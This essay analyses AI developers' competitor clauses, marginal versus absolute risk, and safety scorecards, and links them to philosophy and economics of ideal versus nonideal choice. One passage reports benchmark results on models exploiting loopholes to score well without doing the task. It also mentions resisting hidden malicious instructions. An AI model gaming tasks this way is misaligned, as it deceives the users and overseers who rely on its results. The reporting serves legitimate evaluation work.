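In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) promises that Anthropic will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall protection, delaying development if necessary.

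"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. Version 3.4 requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

A further promise, called "general upleveling", applies to less capable models too. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's, the company will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed it. Williams and Freund welcomed this because it could start a race to the top, and encouraged other companies to copy it. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a release to keep the promise, but the promise does make the better-protected competitor the baseline, whereas the 2024 clause used the worse-protected one.

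The new policy still allows Anthropic to go ahead on the grounds that it adds little risk. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' systems, its next risk report must compare competitors' models and safeguards, show how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what Anthropic did to alert the public and push for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. In 2023 Anthropic could cite a competitor's recklessness to justify weaker precautions only in an emergency. By 2026 this had become one of the ordinary reasons for going ahead, though the company has to argue the point in public.

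Williams and Freund thought this better than keeping the pause commitment and relying on the old escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The temptation remains, because the same argument can still help justify a release. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic may also pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. The company described the version's changes as mostly clarifications.

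OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 version but has more conditions. The company's first framework had no such clause, but the April 2025 version has a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

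Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The promise to stay ahead of the other developer is a weak limit by itself, because if that developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep the promise with very poor ones. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August may drop the clause.

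Google DeepMind moved the other way in 2025. In February it said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and in September it removed that line. The September text still allows the company to adjust its security levels if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. These levels are meant to prevent theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is less protected. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit such comparisons with open models for security measures, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use them for other safeguards.

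Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison into its threshold, so it needs no separate escape clause. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, none of the five interchangeable models in the example would reach it, since an attacker could always use one of the other four. A competitor's release can therefore keep a model from counting as critical under Meta's definition, whereas it can make Anthropic or OpenAI reconsider the safeguards on a model they already regard as dangerous. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

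### What a developer would have to know

A developer can honestly lower its safeguards on these grounds only after establishing that a competitor's model has passed a dangerous threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, and note that the frameworks don't explain how companies would try.

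Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. To assess a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside because companies keep some of them secret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that developers' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so two companies can claim similar commitments while releasing models at very different speeds or to very different users.

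Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's less protected model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues question both conditions, because a terrorist may choose the best-known model over the most dangerous one, and an open model can be harder to set up than a commercial chatbot. The two models must also be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because different models have different strengths.

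Some harms grow with the number of users, whatever competitors do. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or encourages suicide, a second company that relaxes its safeguards exposes more people to the same danger. In such cases, the fact that a competitor already does this is hardly a reason to think the extra risk is small.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The case for marginal risk starts from what one company can change. In the example with five interchangeable models, a developer that paused alone would give up its product to reduce a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points. If its customers moved to a less careful competitor, the risk could rise. Anthropic made a similar argument in February 2026. Its previous policy had promised to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now feared that if it stopped while others continued,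 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure, because a tester can compare what people achieve with and without a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends thresholds based on marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but not usually for new ones, such as AI systems that escape control.

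It also warns against expressing the increase as a percentage of the baseline, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's first policy by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommends that companies define their thresholds by "absolute risk above a given baseline" instead of relative risk. "Absolute" refers here to the size of the increase, so the recommendation still depends on a baseline. But unlike a percentage, an absolute increase can be compared with the limits that other industries place on deaths from accidents.

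The main argument for using absolute risk in the full sense, the total that everyone faces, is that this total can grow when all developers reason about marginal risk at once. A company considering whether to pause alone treats its competitors' conduct as fixed, and each competitor does the same in return. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned that if companies also counted the risk they expected from competitors' future models, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards over time.

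That weakening could happen quickly, if one company's defection triggers several competitor clauses at once, or slowly, if many small and individually reasonable concessions add up unnoticed. Williams and colleagues think both are plausible unless a regulator steps in. The developers' own conditions offer some protection, especially OpenAI's promise to announce any change, but each company would still judge its own small contribution.

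Anthropic's argument is sound for a company that has no influence over its competitors and whose model is easy to replace. It is weaker for loss of control, where withdrawing one of five models removed almost a fifth of the risk, and for a leading company whose policies others copy. The marginal figures are close to useless for a government that can bind all five developers, because it could remove the whole 10% risk, yet five reports of 0.1 points each would give it no reason to try.

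A developer can publish both the absolute risk its models pose and the risk they add to that from competitors' models. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if it thinks the added risk is small. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

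## How scorecards measure the distance from an ideal

Calculating a shortfall requires the remaining risk, R1, and the highest acceptable risk, R*, but developers rarely publish either. Scorecards instead describe an ideal framework or company and measure how many of its features each real one has, and how fully. The score therefore measures distance in features, and a framework with more of them won't necessarily leave less risk.

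SaferAI scores the text of companies' frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute grades the companies themselves. Both drew on earlier designs. Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, AI Lab Watch, last updated in September 2025, covers many safety practices besides frameworks. In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not use it to grade any company.

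### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues took their ideal from industries that have managed serious dangers for decades. They started with an earlier paper, which three of them had helped write, that combined risk management from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practices in AI. They turned that paper's approach into 65 criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the company's decisions. Each heading counts for a quarter of the total score.

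They call this benchmark aspirational and don't claim that AI companies could meet it today. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI frameworks to give the same assurance as risk management in other dangerous industries.

Each of the twelve frameworks gets a score of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on every criterion, which makes 780 scores. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one with decent information but important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team published the reasons for each score.

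One criterion asks whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it would accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI scored 50% because it named a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

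A stricter criterion requires companies to state a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and none scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would refuse to accept. None of the twelve frameworks therefore supplies a usable R*.

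To get a company's total, the researchers multiply its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and add up the results:

S(c) = Σ w(i) × s(c, i)

Here s(c, i) is company c's score on criterion i, w(i) is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. For a few criteria that a company can satisfy in more than one way, the researchers count only the best.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, the median, and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, so it doesn't reflect the rewrite of February 2026.

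### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling uses the same weights, but takes the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion:

C = Σ w(i) × max s(c, i)

Two of the governance criteria illustrate this. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its scaling policy and 10% for its advisory arrangements. OpenAI scored 0% for having such an executive and 90% for its Safety Advisory Group. Averaging the two criteria equally would give Anthropic 42.5% and OpenAI 45%. A company with both Anthropic's executive and OpenAI's advisory group would score 82.5%.

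Over all 65 criteria, such a composite company would score 54%. The median company's 82-point gap therefore consists of 36 points that its peers have already shown to be achievable (54 − 18) and 46 points that no company has reached (100 − 54). The split varies a good deal between the four headings.

| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling | Points peers have reached | Points nobody has reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
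| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 | 46 |

A critic can fairly use the 36 points against an individual company, particularly on governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, internal auditors and senior risk officers, so an AI developer doesn't have to invent them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that in governance, companies mostly haven't adopted practices that already exist, whereas in risk analysis the methods may not exist yet.

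Even so, the 36 points only show that somebody was willing to publish each commitment. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easy to make because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon. Also, a practice that works for one company may not suit another.

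The other 46 points aren't evidence that a company is worse than its peers, but they can support criticism of the whole industry or an argument for more research, stricter regulation or slower development. Some of them probably depend on new science. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model is 6%, and companies mostly describe research they hope to do. But all twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could make that promise tomorrow, so not all 46 points are technically out of reach.

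The 54% ceiling also depends on how finely the researchers divide the ideal. If they had taken the best score under each of the four headings, rather than on each criterion, the ceiling would have been only 37.5%. OpenAI led two of the headings and Anthropic the other two, but neither had the best provision on every criterion within them. Splitting criteria further, or adding companies, can raise the ceiling but never lower it. The ceiling can fall if a leading company weakens its policy, and the median company would then seem to have less to learn from its peers, even though its distance from 100% had not changed.

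How harshly to judge a low score also depends on what a framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company develop its own risk management and letting outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording may suit a company that is still learning which precautions work, but a regulator can't enforce a promise to do whatever seems appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account.

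### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise.

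The reviewers graded companies against descriptions of absolute performance, so a company couldn't earn an A just by being better than the others. The grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results with different weights, as they can with SaferAI's.

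No company scored above a C+ in the Summer 2026 edition. The scorecard's trend row shows each company's previous grade, with an arrow if the grade has changed. The earlier scores below come from the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | None |
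| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | None |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Down |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | | None |

The trend row applies the direction standard by comparing a company's grade with its previous one. A reader can see both that Meta has improved and that it is still far from an A. A company's rank is a poor measure of its own progress. Meta's 0.22-point gain moved it from sixth place to fourth, but Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell, because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further.

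The arrows can mislead because they appear only when a score crosses a grade boundary. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and got a downward arrow, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and got none. OpenAI's change is so small that the institute's report lists the new score as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. Seven of the eight returning companies scored lower than before, a broader decline than the arrows show.

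An overall score can also stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions. Anthropic's overall score hardly changed from the one in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary of the earlier grades, but its grade changed in all six domains. It fell from B to C+ in risk assessment and from A− to B+ in information sharing, and rose in the other four. Its safety frameworks grade rose from C+ to B−, even though reviewers criticised the company for dropping its pause commitment.

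Some of the changes may come from the index itself. The panel gained a member, and the institute kept 35 indicators and added two on current harms, one about safety incidents and one about military use. Meta's grade for current harms dropped from D+ to D−, but the published grades don't show how much of that drop comes from the new indicators.

Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The Future of Life Institute's home page lists the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects, and no later edition.

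### Who chooses the ideal and the weights

A company's score depends on what somebody else decided it ought to do. Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by their own judgment of how much it matters to good risk management. Another team could reasonably decide that keeping a model secure matters more than having a well-organised board.

The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third, and it set the top score for its management risk committee, its external audits and its description of how secure a model should be. Part of the peer ceiling therefore comes from a text that SaferAI helped to write, so the ceiling is less independent of its judges than its name suggests. This doesn't prove that the scoring was biased, since a company with help from risk management specialists will probably write the sort of framework they admire.

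The Future of Life Institute's ideal includes some contested policy positions. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could have excellent security and still do badly on both.

The choice of ideal is also awkward for Chinese companies, which respond more to national regulations and draft standards than to the voluntary pledges common in the United States. The institute gives its reviewers background on Chinese law to make the comparison fairer. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but each still received a D− in that domain, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams.

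### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

In SaferAI's study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind higher, at 20% to Meta's 5%. Google DeepMind also ranked higher in the Future of Life Institute's index, with 2.01 to Meta's 1.32.

Stelling and colleagues explain the difference by what each scorecard counts. Theirs covers only frameworks. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to model how a catastrophe could happen and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count safety research and published information about models, both of which help Google DeepMind.

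This can't be the whole explanation. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence in the safety frameworks domain, yet the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The reviewers also had later evidence and could weigh the indicators as they liked. They praised Google DeepMind for linking its security measures to a recognised set of security levels, and faulted Meta on chemical and biological risks.

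Changing only the weights could put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta in SaferAI's ranking. Google DeepMind scored seven points more than Meta on treating risks, while Meta scored higher in the other three categories. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

A few close decisions could do the same. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. On a criterion of average weight, that choice changes the total by about 0.4 points, so two such decisions would roughly erase Meta's lead, which was only about 0.75 points before rounding. A one-point difference is a poor basis for choosing between these companies, but the 26 points between Anthropic and Cohere are much harder to dismiss.

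### Good texts and poor practice

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues give this example to show that their scores may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them. The scores may also underrate companies that take strong precautions but write little about them. Stelling and colleagues note that only independent audits would let outsiders tell the difference.

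The scorecards also carry a warning that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also score well for promising outside audits, then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

Scorecards may make the problem worse, because companies can improve their scores by writing better documents. Stelling and colleagues accept that public assessment could encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. California's SB 53 gives developers a reason not to make such promises, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Compared with a vague promise, a precise one can therefore earn a company a better score but also put it at greater risk of a fine. A higher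 score is more convincing evidence of a real commitment if the company would be penalized for breaking its promise.

The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct too, so it catches some of these cases. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy did reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute still has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weightings makes the grades less consistent.

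Another approach is to test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task it was given. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. These results don't depend on how well a company writes, but they can't show what the company would do if its next model crossed a dangerous threshold, which a framework is supposed to settle in advance.

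### What a fixed scale reveals

An advantage of scoring a text is that the score falls when a company weakens its wording. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study by Stelling and colleagues, who scored the old and new versions against the same criteria.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, then changed it to "substantially accelerating" research from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". Both companies' scores fell on the affected criteria.

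Readers could easily miss these changes if they compared either new framework only with those of other companies. Comparing it with last year's policy would reveal the changes, but readers might still find it hard to say how much they mattered. Scoring both versions against a fixed ideal puts them on the same scale, so the scores can also show whether the policy moved closer to the ideal or further from it.

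The lower scores show that the text became weaker, but the company's practice may not have changed. The company may also have learned that its original commitment was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of their changes with reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is retreating from its commitments.

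A stable score can also mislead. A framework that scores 34% two years in a row covers the same share of the ideal in both years, even if the models it governs have become far more dangerous.

The comparison also works only if the criteria and their scope stay the same. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and model cards, whereas the later study covers only frameworks. A company's score could have fallen between the two even if its policy hadn't changed.

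Scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models, are also hard to compare from year to year. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But the 2025 edition added indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI scored 14. The researchers would have to score the returning companies again on the 2024 indicators to find out how much of the 18-point fall was a real loss of transparency.

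## Whether an ideal is needed to choose the next step

A developer may not need to describe an ideal framework to decide what to improve next, although researchers who build a scorecard need to do so before they can grade a real one. If the developer can see that one draft of its policy would leave less risk than another, it can adopt the safer draft without settling what a perfect policy would contain. But a developer that only compares its immediate options may choose a series of improvements that never gets it near safety. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in the theory of justice, and economists in the theory of markets.

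### Sen's case for doing without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in a 2006 paper and the 2009 book *The Idea of Justice* that political philosophers spend too much effort describing a perfectly just society and too little comparing imperfect ones. In a lecture of the same title as the book, Sen (2008) compares the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance, with a hypothetical version that insures them all but fixes nothing else. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust puts both in the same category, although the second is plainly better.

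Sen argues that comparing two things doesn't require knowing the best one. People can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without any idea of the perfect picture. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley.

Likewise, people who disagree about the highest acceptable risk, R*, can still agree on which of two draft policies is safer, because R* is the same for both.

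Sen also denies that an ideal is enough to rank alternatives by their distance from it. Societies can depart from perfect justice in different ways, such as by restricting liberty or distributing wealth unfairly, and a description of the perfect society doesn't provide a way to weigh one departure against another. Similarly, a list of ideal features isn't enough to determine whether a company without outside audits falls further short than one with weak security, so scorecards also need weights.

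The comparisons may also fail to rank some pairs of options. Suppose draft A prevents more misuse and is better secured than draft B, while draft C is better secured than A but prevents less misuse. A reviewer can reject B, but may be unable to choose between A and C. Sen accepts that some pairs will remain unranked even with full information, because people can't always settle how much different considerations matter. He thinks an incomplete ranking can still be very useful.

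In *Sen on Justice and Rights*, Kamm observes that Sen neither uses the ideal to make judgments nor treats it as something to pursue. The argument about mountains supports only the first position, because it shows how to compare heights but not how to choose a climbing route.

### Simmons on dead ends

The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that people need a goal to tell a step toward it from a dead end. His paper, *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, defends John Rawls's distinction between describing a perfectly just society and working out how to act in an unjust one. If the aim is eventually to reach a just society, a large improvement that blocks later ones may be worse than a small improvement that doesn't.

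*Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, raises a harder case, in which a society can become more just in the long run only by sacrificing one generation for later ones. The post concludes that theories of how to act need a theory of perfect justice after all.

Suppose a developer's models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the developer can build only one new safeguard. A filter on dangerous answers would cut the risk to 7% this year, but because it checks only conversations, further work on it could never bring the risk below 6%. A system that monitors models as they carry out tasks on their own would cut the risk only to 8% this year, but the developer could extend it until the risk fell to 2%. Monitoring therefore leads to the better result, even though the filter is the better next step.

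Sen could answer that 2% and 6% are two more outcomes to compare, so the developer needs to look further ahead but doesn't need an ideal. That seems right, but whether the filter is a dead end depends on R*, the highest acceptable risk. If R* is 7%, the filter reaches it at once and the developer doesn't need to go further. If it is 3%, only the monitoring can reach it. If it is 0.1%, neither can, and the developer should look for another safeguard or stop building such models. Someone who compared only the two safeguards would choose the monitoring and might never notice that it wasn't enough.

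This argument doesn't identify which real commitments are dead ends. That depends on how companies and governments respond to them, which philosophy can't settle.

### Gaus and the poorly known ideal

Sometimes a society can become more just only by moving away from its ideal. Gerald Gaus called this "The Choice" in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes it as a choice between fairly certain local improvements and the pursuit of an ideal.

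Gaus (2018) imagines a society that has to organise public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs, and can leave each to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote. That makes 81 possible arrangements (3⁴). At present officials handle public goods and the market handles the rest, which scores 50 out of 100 for justice. In the society's ideal, which scores 100, people vote on everything except private goods.

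Letting people vote on public goods would make the society more like its ideal. But the market would still set incomes, so the rich might control the vote, and the score could fall to 40. If officials set incomes instead, the score might rise to 60, but the society would move away from its ideal of self-government.

The conflict arises because the parts affect one another. Gaus uses a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which N is the number of parts and K is the number of other parts that affect each one. When K is 0, each part contributes to the total independently, so bringing any part closer to its best setting raises the total. When K is as high as possible, every part affects every other, and changing one can raise or lower the total unpredictably. When K is between these extremes, a society can reach an arrangement that no single change would improve, even though a very different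 arrangement would be better. Gaus argues that as N and K grow, a society becomes almost certain to face The Choice.

Gaus also doubts that anyone can know the ideal deserves its score of 100. People can predict roughly what one change to their own society would do, but they have never lived in anything like the ideal. They would learn more as they moved toward it, and he thinks they would almost certainly revise their view of it drastically.

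A society should therefore ask how likely it is to reach the ideal. Suppose it can either take the certain 60 or accept 40 for now, with a probability p of later reaching 100 and otherwise no further change. If we ignore the delay, the second option has the higher expected value only if 40 + 60p is more than 60, so p has to exceed one third. If the ideal is worth only 80, p has to exceed one half.

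AI developers could face a similar choice over who decides whether to release a model. Suppose the ideal is an independent regulator with expert staff and full access to the models, but a company's own safety team currently decides. Handing the decision to outside auditors would bring the arrangement closer to the ideal, but if the auditors lacked expertise and access, they might approve a dangerous model that the safety team would have stopped. Giving the safety team more staff and a firm veto might reduce risk more this year, but it would leave even more power inside the company.

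The two aims don't always conflict. The company could strengthen its own team and also pay to train auditors if it has the money for both.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have a more exact version of this problem. In theory, a perfectly competitive market uses resources efficiently if it meets a list of conditions, such as that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an economy can't meet one of these conditions, meeting as many of the others as possible is generally not the best policy. The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* gives the example of a monopoly that charges too much when nothing can be done about it.

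An example with made-up prices shows how this can happen. Tea and coffee each cost a country $4 to import, and it charges a $2 tariff on each, so each sells for $6. A typical customer values coffee at $8 and tea at $7, and so buys coffee. The customer gains $2 and the government collects $2, a total of $4.

The efficient policy is to have no tariffs, but suppose that the government can't remove the one on coffee. It removes the tariff on tea, which brings the country closer to free trade. Tea now sells for $4, and the customer switches to it for a gain of $3. The government collects nothing, so the total gain falls from $4 to $3. The coffee tariff alone does more harm than the two equal tariffs did together, because the customer now buys the drink they like less.

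Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, describes a country that makes one good, imports two others and can't change its tariff on one of the imports. The right policy for the other import depends on how it interacts with the other two goods. If people use it in place of either one, its best tariff lies between zero and the fixed one. If they use it together with the fixed-tariff import, the government should subsidise it. If they use it together with the home-made good, its tariff should be higher than the fixed one.

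Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem doesn't show that people should give up on getting close to an ideal. It concerns the ratios between things that trade off against each other, and it applies when the value of one depends on the amount of another. If several things are each good in themselves and their values add up, Schwarz finds it plausible that the best achievable state is the one closest to the ideal. David Wiens, in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, extends the theorem from economic policy to the choice of moral and political principles, but also finds its implications more specific than people usually think.

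The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who don't know how the parts interact should follow the ideal's rules anyway. He assumed that each further departure from a rule does more damage than the last. On that assumption, a departure in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal one in the right direction does good, so someone who can't tell which direction is right should keep to the rule. Lipsey replies that damage doesn't always grow this way, and gives a case in which a large enough fixed tariff reverses Ng's advice. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* adds that nobody can be sure a change will help without specific knowledge of the market and its links to other markets.

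Lipsey thinks advisers can still make useful improvements case by case, especially when the goal is narrow, such as cutting harmful emissions by a set amount at the lowest cost. They have to combine theory with evidence and a good deal of judgment.

### Protecting model weights from states

The theory of the second best may apply to security at AI companies. A state that stole a model's weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards, so an ideal developer would secure its weights against even the best-resourced governments. Anthropic's earlier policy gave few details about its highest security tiers, but Karnofsky says people generally understood those tiers to require this level of protection.

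In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to build it in time. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky cited a study in which the research organisation RAND found that its highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky also said that when Anthropic worked towards ASL-3, a lower tier, it put much of its effort into a few measures to protect the weights, especially limits on how much data could leave its network. He considered those limits a fairly good bet, but worried that concentrating on them had led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against many kinds of attack.

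Suppose theft by states adds 4 percentage points to a developer's risk, and ordinary security failures add another 4. Twenty security teams could stop the states completely. With fewer than 20, a determined state would nearly always find another way in, so each team would remove only 0.05 points. Each team working on ordinary security would remove 0.3 points, up to 10 teams. An ideal developer would have 30 teams, with 20 working against states and 10 on ordinary security, and would reduce total risk from 8% to 1%.

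This developer has only nine teams.

| How the nine teams divide their work | Points removed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six against states, three on ordinary security | 1.2 | 6.8% |
| All nine on ordinary security | 2.7 | 5.3% |

The option in the first row copies the ideal developer's two-to-one ratio and does much worse. It might still score higher on a scorecard that counted features, because the company would have more of the protections on the ideal list.

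The result depends on the assumption that a partial defence is almost useless against a state. If each layer instead deterred some attackers, so that every team working against states removed 0.2 points, the gap would shrink to 0.6 points. If each team removed more than 0.3 points, the developer should assign those teams to defending against states first. Karnofsky raised his worry from inside the company and published no figures on where its effort would have done the most good. He still considered the security of model weights extremely important.

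Some defences against states, such as specially designed hardware, may take years to develop. A developer that assigns every team to ordinary security could make the best choice each year and still have no such defence when it needs one. This is Simmons's dead end, and to avoid it the developer must keep the goal in mind even while it can't reach it.

### Demsetz and what counts as attainable

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz warned against the "nirvana approach", his name for condemning real arrangements because they are worse than an unattainable ideal. He wanted people to compare real arrangements with one another. Lipsey defends markets in this way, arguing that they coordinate economic activity better than any known alternative, without claiming that they do it perfectly.

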